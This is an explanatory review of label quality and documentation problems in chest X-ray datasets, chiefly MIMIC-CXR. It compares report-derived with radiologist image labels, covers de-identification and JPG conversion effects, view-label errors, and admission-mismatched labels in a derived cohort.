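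| Category | Present on image | On image, absent from report | In report, absent from image | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Edema | 78 | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Support devices | 261 | 53 | 13 | 0.74 |
| No Finding | 62 | 38 | 40 | 0.29 |

The direction of the error depends on the condition. Two thirds of the enlarged hearts are missing from the report labels. Effusions are rarely missing, but at least 41% of the positive effusion labels belong to images on which most image readers saw no fluid. The report reader labeled 64 studies "No Finding", and the image readers agreed on 24 of them.

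Some disagreement comes from the labeling instructions rather than from what people saw. The person labeling the reports had to mark only the most specific condition, so when a report described an enlarged heart, they left the broader category, enlarged cardiomediastinum, blank. The image readers marked both. As a result, 223 of the 253 images with an enlarged cardiomediastinum have no matching report label. This count therefore doesn't measure how often radiologists overlook a wide mediastinum.

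Jain and colleagues then tried to predict the image readers' labels from the report text. They had such labels for only a few hundred studies, so they used an image model in place of the radiologists. They trained it on Stanford images, ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images, and trained a language model to predict its output from the MIMIC-CXR impressions. Finally, they converted the language model's predictions into yes-or-no labels with a step fitted on the Stanford test studies. The resulting labeler, VisualCheXbert, had an average F1 of 0.68 against the image readers over eight categories, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler.

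Much of that gain doesn't require rereading the text. When Jain and colleagues applied the same kind of last step to CheXpert's own labels, they got 0.65. The step uses the other labels as clues. For example, an edema label in the report roughly doubles the odds of an enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image, since heart failure can cause both. This brings the labels closer to the images on average, but each patient's label becomes partly a guess from the other conditions in the report. For edema and effusion, where the radiologist often knew more than the image shows, VisualCheXbert did no better than CheXpert.

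### Labeling the same cases twice

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on MIMIC-CXR and on a second set of cases from Cambridge University Hospitals in England. The Cambridge set has 650 studies from 2019 to 2021, each with one frontal image and its report. Two consultant radiologists labeled the images without the reports or any patient history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labeled the reports without the images.

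For MIMIC-CXR, the team chose 735 frontal images, mostly from studies whose reports a radiologist had labeled for the original test of the labelers. The team relabeled these reports because the text has changed between versions of the dataset and no longer always matches the old labels. They labeled the findings and the impression separately. Two radiologists labeled the images. Their disagreements were not resolved, and a condition counted as present if either of them had marked it.

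The kappa here is a weighted one that treats the labels as an ordered scale from negative through uncertain to positive. A disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between either of them and uncertain. Fytas and colleagues concentrated on the four conditions with enough cases:

| Comparison | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
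| Cambridge, two readers of the image | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Cambridge, two readers of the report | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Cambridge, image against report | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.40 to 0.43 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| MIMIC-CXR, two readers of the image | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| MIMIC-CXR, findings against impression | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MIMIC-CXR, image against findings | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
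| MIMIC-CXR, image against impression | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

In Cambridge, as at Stanford, the report labels and image labels disagree in both directions. Across twelve conditions, 59% of positive image labels had negative report labels, and 40% of positive report labels had negative image labels. Three quarters of the atelectasis cases that the image readers saw had no positive report label.

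The low figure of 0.08 for consolidation is partly due to differences in wording. A radiologist can call a shadow "consolidation" or use the broader term "lung opacity". One of the two radiologists marked consolidation on 181 of the MIMIC-CXR images and lung opacity on 23, while the other marked consolidation on 40 and lung opacity on 150. Their combined totals are close (204 and 190), which suggests that they saw many of the same shadows but named them differently.

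An image counted as showing consolidation if at least one reader marked it, so at least 181 images did, compared with 37 findings sections. Because of this gap, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.28 with uncertain labels counted as negative, even if every consolidation in the reports had matched one of the 181 images. The senior radiologist in Cambridge also noted that doctors writing reports use the patient's history to choose between such terms, and that readers without that history choose differently.

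The low agreement between two sections of the same report is more surprising. Mean agreement over the four conditions is 0.34 in the paper's table, though its text gives 0.31. Perfect agreement is unlikely because an impression leaves out minor findings and adds interpretation, but one would expect a radiologist who puts an effusion in the impression to have described it in the findings too. Reports that have only one of the two sections may account for part of the disagreement. The findings labels mark effusion as present, absent or uncertain in only 456 of the 735 reports.

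In MIMIC-CXR-JPG, two images that look alike can get different labels if the software read the impression section of one report and the findings section of the other.

### The enlarged heart

*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme disagreement so far. Radiologists reviewed 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies and judged the heart enlarged in 1,080 of them. Only 14 of those (1.3%) had a positive cardiomegaly label, even though uncertain labels counted as positive. Kappa was 0.011, close to chance, and the results were the same for CheXpert and NegBio. Agreement was higher but still low for effusion (0.319) and atelectasis (0.120).

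The 1.3% is not an error rate for MIMIC-CXR. Of the 2,160 studies, 1,998 (92%) were labelled "No Finding", compared with about a third of the whole dataset. Only 16 had a positive cardiomegaly label, so the labels could have matched at most 16 of the 1,080 enlarged hearts. The audit covered only PA images of inpatients who never went to intensive care. These patients were probably less ill than most, but that hardly seems enough to explain so few cardiomegaly labels, because such labels are common on PA images. Rafferty and colleagues assembled a set of PA images from MIMIC-CXR for their experiments, and 5,737 of them had a cardiomegaly label.

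Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues also report that nearly half of the "No Finding" studies (979 of 1,998) showed an enlarged heart. The share is this high because they matched patients with enlarged hearts to an equal number without, and nearly the whole sample was labeled "No Finding". The 1,080 patients with enlarged hearts seem to be all those they found among 14,200 relabeled examinations. If so, the share with an enlarged heart was about 8% before matching, which is much more believable for a group with mostly clean reports.

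Of the 1,066 enlarged hearts without a positive label, 55 had a report that explicitly ruled the condition out, 32 had a report of other abnormalities, and 979 were labeled "No Finding". Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues count the 979 as cases that the report didn't mention and conclude that reporting habits, not errors in label extraction, cause the disagreement. But the labeling software usually reads only the impression, so some of these reports may describe the enlarged heart in the findings. Impressions often omit an enlarged heart that the findings describe. Of the 735 reports that Fytas and colleagues labeled, 188 describe one in the findings and 101 in the impression.

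The same 735 studies contradict the audit in another way. The two radiologists who looked at the images marked cardiomegaly on 27 and 9 of them, rejecting most of the cases described in the reports. In the audit, by contrast, the image readers found hundreds of enlarged hearts that the labels lacked.

The two groups of radiologists had different information. Those in the audit had PA images, lateral views where available, and the report. Those working with Fytas and colleagues had a single frontal image, presumably often an AP view. AP views magnify the heart, so a cautious reader may decline to call a heart enlarged on one. Readers also use different thresholds for cardiomegaly. On the Cambridge images, one consultant marked it on 153 and the other on 21.

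A positive cardiomegaly label is probably more reliable than a missing one. In the audit, the radiologists agreed with 14 of the 16 positive labels. At Stanford, the report reader marked 15 hearts as enlarged that the image readers considered normal, but did not mark 101 that the image readers considered enlarged. So a developer who assumes that every study without the label shows a normal heart will count many enlarged hearts as normal.

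### Checking the positive labels

Rafferty and colleagues' review of 120 MIMIC-CXR images tested positive labels directly. Overall the two radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels:

| Label | Radiologist 1 agreed | Radiologist 2 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% |
| No Finding | 85% | 80% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% |
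| "Lung Cancer" | 15% | 30% |

The last row is not a fair test of the labels, because "Lung Cancer" is Rafferty and colleagues' name for the category "lung lesion", and a lesion can be many things besides cancer. Without that row, the overall figures rise to 59% and 65%. On a similar sample from CheXpert, both radiologists agreed with about half of the labels.

With 20 images per label, each image changes a percentage by five points, so only large differences are informative. The low figure for pneumothorax is consistent with the many missed negations in the labeler's own test. A small pneumothorax is also hard to see on a frontal image, so some of the rejected labels may be correct.

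Rafferty and colleagues' radiologists saw the label and could accept or reject it, which probably raises agreement. The Stanford readers started from a blank form. This difference may be one reason the radiologists in the review accepted at least 80% of the "No Finding" labels, while the Stanford readers confirmed fewer than half. The review also can't show how many conditions the labels miss, because apart from "No Finding" it sampled only images that already had a positive label.

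### Radiologists disagree about images

The image readers disagreed with each other, so it is hard to defend treating the image-derived labels as the truth and every mismatch as an error in the report. The two Cambridge consultants had a kappa of only 0.15 for atelectasis, lower than the agreement between their adjudicated labels and the reports. Rafferty and colleagues' two radiologists gave opposite answers on 24 of the 120 images. In 19 of those, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the condition.

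In 2023, Abdalla and Fine used labels from eight radiologists for the 500 Stanford test images to study how labeling schemes differ and how noisy the supposedly trustworthy "gold" labels are. A catalogue entry for the data, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), reports more than 90% agreement for pneumothorax and support devices, but low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation.

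The agreement on support devices is impressive because about half of the images show one. The agreement on pneumothorax is less impressive because fewer than 50 of the 500 images show it, so chance alone would produce high agreement. Pneumonia and consolidation are just as uncommon in this set, which makes the low agreement on them more striking.

*Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* lists the reader's experience, preferred terms and place of training among the likely causes of these differences, along with how common a disease is where the reader works. A majority vote among several readers reduces the effect of personal habits, but the readers still lack the patient's history and earlier images.

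In the Cambridge data, the final adjudicated labels for atelectasis have exactly the same counts as one consultant's labels: 165 positive, 37 uncertain and 448 negative. The other consultant marked only 44 images as positive. The final counts for cardiomegaly and support devices also match the first consultant's exactly. The senior radiologist appears to have sided with that consultant throughout for these three categories, so the "image-derived" reference for atelectasis is close to one person's opinion.

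People who label reports agree much better, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 in Cambridge. Fytas and colleagues rightly describe this as reproducibility. It doesn't show that the reports are correct, because both consultants were reading the same sentences, written by a radiologist who had already decided what the image showed. A fair comparison of the two sources would need two radiologists to write separate reports on the same patient, each with the full history. Their reports would surely agree less often than two people reading one report.

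The better source of labels therefore depends on what is being claimed about the model. Image-derived labels are better for showing that it can detect what is visible on a single X-ray, while report-derived labels are better for showing that it reaches the same conclusions as a radiologist who knows the patient. However, a model that receives only the image has little chance of reaching those conclusions when they depended on information outside the image.

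### Does the choice change which model looks best?

Fytas and colleagues scored 34 models on the Cambridge images and 26 on the MIMIC-CXR images, using both kinds of label for each dataset. They then ranked the models by AUROC and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the rankings were. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

Across all the models, the image-based and report-based rankings were similar, with correlations in Cambridge of 0.96 for effusion and at least 0.80 for each of the other three conditions. Among the ten vision-language models, which learn from images paired with reports, the correlation for atelectasis was only about 0.2 after the team had trained them further on about 13,000 other Cambridge images. A version of one model, GLoRIA, ranked first on the report labels and ninth on the image labels. On MIMIC-CXR,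 the corresponding models' rankings for consolidation were essentially uncorrelated (0.00 for the findings and −0.04 for the impression).

These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because the models were nearly tied. Nine of the ten had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.77 for atelectasis in Cambridge, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. All ten were between 0.79 and 0.82 for consolidation on MIMIC-CXR. Models this close would change places on almost any new set of test cases, even with labels of the same kind. Fytas and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is fragile because the scores are so close. The experiment does show that a lead of 0.02 on one reference standard is no reason to choose a model, though it doesn't show that image labels and report labels favour different types of model. Leads in benchmark tables are often that small.

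The scores themselves change more clearly with the choice of labels. For effusion on MIMIC-CXR, the ten further-trained models had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 against the image labels, but 0.82 to 0.85 against labels from the findings and 0.83 to 0.86 against labels from the impression. All ten had learned from report-derived labels, yet they agreed better with the labels people assigned by looking at the images. This is probably because the image contains little information about what a radiologist knew from earlier films or chose to leave out of the report, so a model can't learn to reproduce those decisions. Two papers using different labels could therefore correctly report AUROCs almost 0.1 apart for the same model and images.

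### When a CT scan or a later diagnosis can settle it

Computed tomography (CT) can resolve some of these disputes because it shows the chest in cross-section, without the overlap that makes a flat image ambiguous. It suits conditions with a definite physical presence, such as a lung nodule, or air (pneumothorax) or fluid around the lung. A nodule changes little in a week, but air and fluid can appear or drain within hours, so a CT scan used to check for them has to be taken soon after the X-ray.

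Using CT as the reference also limits the comparison to patients who had a CT scan. Doctors often order one because the X-ray was unclear or the illness serious, so results from these patients may not hold for the rest. CT shows small effusions and nodules that no one could see on the X-ray, and counting these as misses measures the limits of chest X-rays as well as those of the model. That is useful to a hospital deciding whether an X-ray is enough, but it is a poor way to test whether a model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist.

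Symptoms, laboratory tests and response to treatment are better evidence of whether a patient has pneumonia than a second opinion on the X-ray. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* takes its abnormality labels from radiology reports and its disease labels from the diagnoses recorded at discharge. Researchers could do something similar with MIMIC-CXR because its patient ID numbers match those in MIMIC-IV, the same hospital's public collection of electronic health records.

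Discharge diagnoses also have weaknesses. They cover the whole hospital stay, so they may include pneumonia that a patient developed a week after a clear X-ray. The doctors who made the diagnosis had usually read the X-ray report, so an error in the report can carry over into the diagnosis. Categories such as lung opacity have no corresponding discharge diagnosis, because they only describe how an X-ray looks.

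## What do the files and documentation omit, alter or misstate?

The images and reports in MIMIC-CXR differ somewhat from what the hospital's radiologists saw and wrote, and some descriptions of the dataset are wrong. De-identification removed dates and part of the clinical background from the reports. Conversion to JPG merged shades of gray that are distinct in the original files. Most of the documentation errors are harmless, but two can mislead researchers: the claim that the patients came from intensive care, and a mismatch between the radiologist's test labels and the current text of the reports.

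### Where the patients came from

Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *RadJEPA*, trained an image model on five chest X-ray datasets and listed the patients in MIMIC-CXR as an "ICU" (intensive care) cohort. The mistake is easy to make because MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, and earlier databases in the series did cover intensive care. But the makers of MIMIC-CXR selected patients through the emergency department, and 66% of the images come from PA and lateral examinations, not the portable AP ones usual in intensive care. Because a PA and lateral examination usually gives two images, the share of examinations is lower, probably about 55%.

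Most of the images aren't emergency X-rays. *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) matches the X-rays to the hospital's records of emergency stays and finds that 77,912 studies, about a third of the total, took place during one. The true share may be higher, because every patient should have at least one emergency X-ray and the matched studies cover only 46,106 patients, or 71%. PhysioNet's *The MIMIC-CXR Database* (2019), the page for the first release, describes the group differently, as "patients admitted to" the hospital, which would leave out people whom the emergency department treated and sent home.

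Khan and colleagues also list 188,546 patients, nearly three times the actual number. The figure may be a count of examinations. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) had the same figure and the same "ICU" label two years earlier. That paper introduced RAD-DINO, the model whose data setup Khan and colleagues followed, so they probably copied the error from it. *Advancing Medical Radiograph Representation Learning* (2024) lists about 232,000 images and 367,000 reports for MIMIC-CXR. The two totals appear to be swapped, and both are slightly off.

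The "ICU" label can mislead readers who want to know whether a model suits their own patients. They would expect far more tubes and serious disease than the dataset contains. The label doesn't affect the models' scores, because the models learned from the files and not from the description.

### Counts and versions

The official record doesn't agree on how many patients there are. Johnson and colleagues count 65,379 in the dataset paper, but MIT's documentation site has 64,588, a figure that the survey *Diagnostic Captioning* (2021) repeats. The number of studies also varies:

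| Source | Images | Studies or reports | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet, first release (January 2019) | 371,920 | 227,943 studies | – |
| Johnson and colleagues, version 1.0.0 (August 2019) | 371,920 | 224,548 studies, but 227,943 reports | – |
| Johnson and colleagues, dataset paper (December 2019) | 377,110 | 227,835 studies | 65,379 |
| MIT, documentation site | 377,110 | 227,835 studies | 64,588 |
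| Johnson and colleagues, JPG version 2.1.0 (2024) | 377,110 | 227,827 labeled, but 227,943 reports | – |

The lower patient count is within two of 64,586, the number Johnson and colleagues give for the training set alone, so someone may have copied it from the wrong row of a table. The count of 227,943 reports is 108 higher than the current number of studies. The dataset's makers don't explain the difference, but the higher count probably dates from an early build, before they dropped some reports.

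In the release notes, Johnson and colleagues call the images in version 2.0.0 "identical" to those in version 1.0.0, although the earlier version lacked the test set. A paper based on version 1.0.0 can't have used the official test set, so its scores aren't directly comparable with later ones. The other differences are too small to matter, and even the patient counts differ by only 1.2%.

Version numbers can also be confusing. MIT's site still lists 2.0.0 as the current version of MIMIC-CXR, although version 2.1.0 came out in July 2024 and added anonymous identifiers for doctors. MIMIC-CXR-JPG has its own version 2.1.0, which PhysioNet dates to March 2024 and which added the radiologist's labels for the test reports. "MIMIC-CXR 2.1.0" in a paper could therefore refer to either dataset, but only MIMIC-CXR-JPG contains labels.

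### Test labels and changed reports

The mismatch between the radiologist's labels and the reports is more serious, because researchers use those labels to evaluate labelers. Two of the labeled reports match no released study, as Park and colleagues also found. The text of others has changed, which is why Fytas and colleagues relabeled them. The labels and the released reports therefore seem to come from different versions of the dataset.

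The makers also replaced sequential study numbers with random ones between versions 1.0 and 2.0, and may have lost track of the two reports at that point. The changed text is harder to deal with. If the radiologist labeled a report that mentioned a small effusion, and the released version omits that sentence, a labeler that correctly leaves effusion blank would lose a point. Some apparent errors on this test set may therefore come from changes in the text, so anyone comparing two labelers with close scores should reread the reports on which they differ.

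### What de-identification did to the images

US privacy rules let a hospital share patient data without consent if it removes a fixed list of identifiers, including names, dates and record numbers. A DICOM file can hold these in its metadata and in the image itself, since many X-ray machines write text there.

Johnson and colleagues used Orthanc, an open-source server for medical images, to replace the identifying numbers in the metadata with new ones. They deleted free-text fields with no scientific value. In the rest, they replaced entries with standard wording from hand-made tables and removed any text the tables didn't cover. This makes the fields easier to search, but it probably removed unusual notes about how staff took an X-ray. The team then reviewed every distinct value left in the metadata and found no identifying information.

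The pictures took more work. The software processed each one in four steps:

1. It made high-contrast, two-tone versions of the image, using three different brightness thresholds, so that any text would stand out.
2. It ran Tesseract, a text recognition program, on the results.
3. It compared the recognized text with patterns typical of names, dates and record numbers. The patterns were deliberately broad, to allow for misread characters.
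4. It painted a black rectangle over anything suspicious and left other text, such as markers for the patient's left and right.

Two people then each reviewed 6,900 of the processed images. They set aside 180 for a second look, and none contained identifying information. If the 6,900 were a random sample, this result is compatible with up to about 160 images in the whole dataset containing identifying information.

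The reviewers checked only for identifiers that the software had missed. Johnson and colleagues don't report how often the software's black rectangles cover part of the lung, or text that a radiologist would have needed. Users of the DICOM files can check this because the header stores each rectangle's coordinates. The metadata table in the JPG release omits these coordinates, so anyone with only the JPGs must guess whether a black patch came from the software.

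Some of the text left on the images gives a clue to how ill the patient was, and a model could learn to use it. The reviewers queried images marked "MICU", for medical intensive care unit, but decided that a location in the hospital doesn't identify anyone, which is reasonable as far as privacy is concerned.

### What de-identification did to the reports

Each report exported from the hospital's system had up to four parts: an addendum, a header with patient details, clinical information imported from the health record, and the main text. The dataset's creators deleted the header, the clinical information and the electronic signatures. Software then searched the rest for identifiers and replaced each with three underscores, whatever its length. It also removed doctors' names, years, and the names of large places such as states and countries, although the privacy rules didn't require this.

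To test the software that removes identifiers, the dataset's makers marked every identifier in 2,238 reports by hand. The software had missed 8 of 9,778: three doctors' names that are also ordinary words (such as "Rose"), one misspelled doctor's name, two mistyped dates and two sets of doctors' initials. None was a patient's name. The makers removed these eight, but at the same rate about 800 similar fragments would remain in the reports they didn't check by hand. Because this estimate is based on only eight misses, the real number could easily be half or twice that.

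It isn't entirely clear which software this test evaluated. The dataset paper describes a rule-based program, while the dataset page by Johnson and colleagues describes the same rules combined with a new neural network. The test also doesn't measure how much harmless text the software removed. A program that searches for names could delete a medical term that contains one, such as "Kerley lines" (a sign of fluid in the lung) or "Swan-Ganz catheter". The underscores look the same in every case, so a reader can't tell whether they replaced a date, a doctor's name or a diagnosis.

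Many radiologists repeat the reason for the examination in the main text, so it is often still available when the imported clinical information has been lost. The sample report on MIT's site still has its indication, a woman with a suspected pleural effusion, although her age is missing. Where the radiologist didn't repeat the reason, a researcher can't tell what the doctor who ordered the X-ray was looking for, or whether that influenced the diagnosis.

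The same sample shows the problem with references to earlier images. The comparison line contains only underscores, yet the findings describe effusions on both sides as new and some opacities as "better seen in prior CT". A model that receives only this X-ray can't determine whether an effusion is new. The CT scan isn't in the dataset, because MIMIC-CXR's only images are X-rays.

Developers can supply some of the missing context by giving the model the patient's previous X-ray. But this is impossible for 29% of the studies, which are the first in the dataset for each of its 65,379 patients. The radiologist may still have had an older X-ray, from before 2011 or from another hospital. Models trained to write reports from single images learn to make comparisons anyway, and regularly describe changes since an earlier scan they were not given.

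### Shifted dates

The makers picked a random amount for each patient and moved all of that patient's dates by it, so that the first admission falls in a year between 2100 and 2200. One patient's X-rays from a week apart in March 2013 might be dated August 14 and August 21, 2151. Another patient X-rayed on one of those same days in 2013 would end up in a different year. The time of day stays the same.

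Shifting each patient's dates preserves the order of that patient's X-rays and the time between them. The dates are the only guide to the order, because the study numbers are random. But dates can't be compared between patients, so researchers can't look for winter peaks in pneumonia or compare weekends with weekdays.

The shifted dates also make it impossible to train a model on patients from 2011 to 2014 and test it on those from 2015 and 2016. This kind of test is useful because hospitals change over time, and models are always used on patients who come after those in the training data. Johnson and colleagues mention that the Boston hospital's report templates changed over the years, but researchers can't use the shifted dates to find out when that happened or whether it affected the labels.

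### Conversion to JPG

The DICOM files use 16 bits per pixel, enough for thousands of shades of gray. A radiologist's workstation can display any part of that range, for example by spreading the shades of the lung across the screen's full range of brightness. An ordinary JPG has only 256 shades. The dataset's makers converted the images to JPG by rescaling the pixel values, equalizing the histogram and compressing the result.

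Rescaling maps the lowest value in the image to 0 and the highest to 255. Take an invented image whose values run from 200 to 3,800. A pixel with the value 1,100 becomes:

255 × (1,100 − 200) / (3,800 − 200) = 63.75, cut to 63

Every value from 1,090 to 1,103 becomes 63, so fourteen shades merge into one. How many merge depends on the brightest and darkest values in the image. If a metal object raised the highest value to 7,400, each new shade would cover about 28 old ones, leaving half as many shades to show the lung.

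Histogram equalization then spreads the shades so that each is about equally common. A pixel's new value is about 255 times the share of pixels in the image that are as dark or darker. If 40% of the pixels are at level 63 or below, level 63 becomes about 102. In an image with a wide black border, 60% might be that dark, and the same level becomes 153. The same tissue can look much brighter in one JPG than in another only because the first has a wider border.

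The last step, JPG compression, discards some fine detail to save space. The makers used a quality setting of 95 out of 100, at which the loss is usually hard to see.

Nobody can reverse these steps from the JPG alone, because they merge some shades and the release doesn't record the original range or histogram. The steps preserve the order of the shades, so a dense area still looks paler than a less dense one. The loss is smaller than it would be for CT, where each pixel value is a calibrated measure of density. It is probably unimportant for a large effusion and more of a concern for faint signs, such as the thin edge of a small pneumothorax.

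In *Instruction-Guided Lesion Segmentation for Chest X-rays with Automatically Generated Large-Scale Dataset*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used RadEdit, an image-editing model, to turn abnormal X-rays into normal-looking ones so that they could locate disease by comparing the two. The results were significantly worse with the JPGs, so they switched to the DICOM files. But RadEdit was trained on the DICOM version, so this mainly shows that a model does worse on images prepared differently from its training data. A model trained on the JPGs might do as well.

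Johnson and colleagues describe the conversion incorrectly. They write that they inverted some images so that "air in the image appears white" and the space outside the body appears black, which is contradictory because the space outside the body is air. In the released images, air is black both inside and outside the body, as on any ordinary chest X-ray. A hospital that followed their description when preparing its own images would give the model inverted ones.

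The note also describes the JPGs as 12-bit, which would allow 4,096 shades, but the conversion produces 8-bit images with 256. The note leaves out the multiplication by 255, so following its steps literally would turn almost every pixel into 0. The published code is more reliable than this description.

### Wrong and missing views

About 0.28% of the images in MIMIC-CXR have the wrong view in their metadata, and another 4.18%, nearly 16,000 images, have no view recorded. Researchers found the wrong labels by running an image classifier, trained to tell frontal from lateral views, on the dataset and checking the images it flagged. They corrected 1,054 labels.

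The 0.28% is a minimum. PA and AP images are both frontal, so the classifier couldn't detect when one was labeled as the other. For research on the heart, those errors matter more than a stray lateral image, which is easy to spot. AP views magnify the heart, and a researcher who mistakes one for a PA view may interpret the magnification as disease.

The missing view labels are easier to deal with. Johnson and colleagues sort all but 150 of the images into frontal and lateral, so they presumably filled most of the gaps from other fields. The metadata table includes a second view field. But a researcher who selects images by the main field alone will drop the unlabeled ones without noticing. If those images come mostly from particular machines or wards, dropping them also changes the mix of patients.

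The dataset's creators ran the DICOM files through a validator, but it only checks whether entries follow the standard's rules, so it would accept "AP" for a lateral image. The dataset paper includes an image whose recorded orientation is wrong.

The same check found 83 images too badly cropped or distorted to interpret. The classifier used to find them had detected only 17 of 20 known examples, so there are probably a few more. The check also found 421 reports with conflicting references to the patient's sex. Many of these may be dictation errors, but some could contain text from another patient's report.

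Wrong view labels appear to be more common in a larger collection at Emory University in Atlanta. In *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies in Large-Scale Chest X-ray*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues report that 46,512 of the 2,486,502 images they prepared were lateral images labeled AP. That is 1.87%, nearly seven times the rate of wrong views in MIMIC-CXR. The comparison is rough because they reported errors found while preparing their data, whereas MIMIC-CXR's makers had already cleaned theirs. Still, it suggests that wrong view labels are common in hospital files and not peculiar to the Boston hospital.

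Li and colleagues also compared the images within each study and found 1,782 exact duplicates with different identifiers. Another 397,384 images, 16% of the total, had been contrast-enhanced without any mention in the metadata. That count depends on the assumption that the noisier of two similar images is the enhanced one. If something similar happened in Boston, where MIMIC-CXR was collected, some of the DICOM files that researchers treat as raw are already processed.

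### Which machine took the image?

The metadata table in the JPG release gives the view, the type of examination, the patient's position, the date and time, and the image size, but nothing about the scanner or the exposure. Both affect how an X-ray looks, and without them researchers can't use the release to test a model separately on images from each type of machine.

The DICOM files may have more information. The dataset paper gives the rules the makers followed to clean the metadata but doesn't list the fields they kept. They aimed to keep "useful parameters stored in descriptive attributes". They did not choose the DICOM standard's option to keep the device's identity, so serial numbers and station names should be gone. The rules don't require removing exposure settings such as the tube voltage. Whether a given file still has them depends on what the machine recorded and what the makers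 considered useful, so a researcher has to open the headers to find out.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders found many of these faults because the makers of MIMIC-CXR published so much. Users can check a label against the report and a JPG against the DICOM file. MIT-LCP's *MIMIC-CXR Code Repository* contains the programs that produced the JPG release and its labels, so anyone can see what the conversion did despite the confused description. Its owners archived it in August 2021, so the code is still available but no longer changes. Numbered versions also let users trace a discrepancy to a particular release.

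The makers deleted doctors' signatures during de-identification, so researchers could hardly test whether a label depends on who wrote the report. Anonymous codes added in 2024 restore some of this information and make such tests possible. Every study now has a code for the doctor who ordered it and one for the attending doctor, and 83,021 studies also have one for a resident radiologist.

Users can check much less in ChestX-ray14 because the NIH never published the reports and released the images only as reduced-size PNG files, which may no longer show everything the radiologist saw. Khan and colleagues list the dataset's patient group as "not specified".

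The de-identification software is the main part of MIMIC-CXR that outsiders can't inspect. Its makers kept the code private because it relied on real patient information. Other researchers can look for its mistakes in the released files, but they can't run it to see what it removed.

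## What happens when the data are copied, merged or relabeled?

Copies of MIMIC-CXR and similar datasets often lack the information users need to find errors. In one cohort derived from MIMIC-CXR, nearly two thirds of the images were labeled with diagnoses from a different hospital admission, and a simple lookup table scored almost as well as the best model. Copies can also circulate without the access rules that protect the patients, who never gave individual consent.

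### How a copy loses its history

A derived dataset can preserve the links to its source data. MIMIC-CXR-JPG, for example, keeps the original patient and study numbers, so a user can trace any label back to its report.

Less careful copying removes these links. Suppose someone training a pneumonia classifier shrinks the images, numbers them from 1 and sorts them into two folders, "pneumonia" and "normal". Without patient numbers, nobody can keep one patient's images from ending up in both the training and the test data. "Normal" might mean that the original label was "No Finding", or only that it wasn't pneumonia, and the uncertain cases could be in either folder. If the original makers later correct a wrong label or view, the copy will still have the mistake.

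Relabeling can improve the labels, but people may later mistake the relabeled images for new ones. For a 2018 competition, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) took about 30,000 images from ChestX-ray14, asked radiologists to mark possible pneumonia on them, and renamed the files. The society also published a list matching the new names to the old ones. But someone who gets the images from another website may not know about the list, and may train a model on ChestX-ray14 and then test it on the RSNA images as if they showed different patients.

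### Diagnoses from the wrong admission

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, audited a published cohort that joins MIMIC-CXR images to hospital records from MIMIC-IV. The cohort has 29,083 images of 10,479 patients, with one image per hospital admission. Its eight labels (pneumonia, tuberculosis, bronchitis, arthritis, fracture, lung cancer, scoliosis and "lung infection") come from the hospital's diagnosis codes, not from the radiology reports. Two of the auditors had also worked on the study that introduced the cohort.

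The cohort's public code leaves out the step that attached the labels to the images, so the team had to reconstruct it. They retrieved the diagnosis codes for all 75,339 admissions of these patients and looked for a rule that would reproduce the labels. They found one that worked for all but two patients. It takes the admission in the patient's last row of the file, searches the titles of that admission's diagnosis codes for keywords, and gives the resulting labels to all of the patient's images. The rows aren't in date order, so the last one may not be the latest admission.

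For example, a woman might come to the hospital with pneumonia and return three years later with a broken hip. If the second admission is in her last row, both X-rays get the label "fracture" and neither gets "pneumonia".

Only 36.0% of the images, exactly one per patient, have labels from their own admission. Another 31.9% have labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. Some labels from other admissions are still right, because conditions such as scoliosis persist. When Bui and colleagues applied the same rule to each image's own admission, at least one of the eight labels changed for 10,707 images, or 37% of all the images and 58% of those with labels from another admission.

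The keywords caused a separate problem. For "lung cancer", the rule accepted any code containing "malignant neoplasm", whichever organ the cancer was in. Only 14.4% of the patients with this label had a code for cancer that began in the lung or its airways. Several other labels were also misleading:

| Label | Positive patients with a code that fits the label | What else the keyword matched |
|---|---|---|
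| Lung cancer | 14.4% | Cancers of any other organ |
| Lung infection | 5.4% | Any diagnosis ending in "infection" |
| Tuberculosis | 11.1% | Skin-test reactions, past tuberculosis |
| Fracture | 75.6% | Osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture" |

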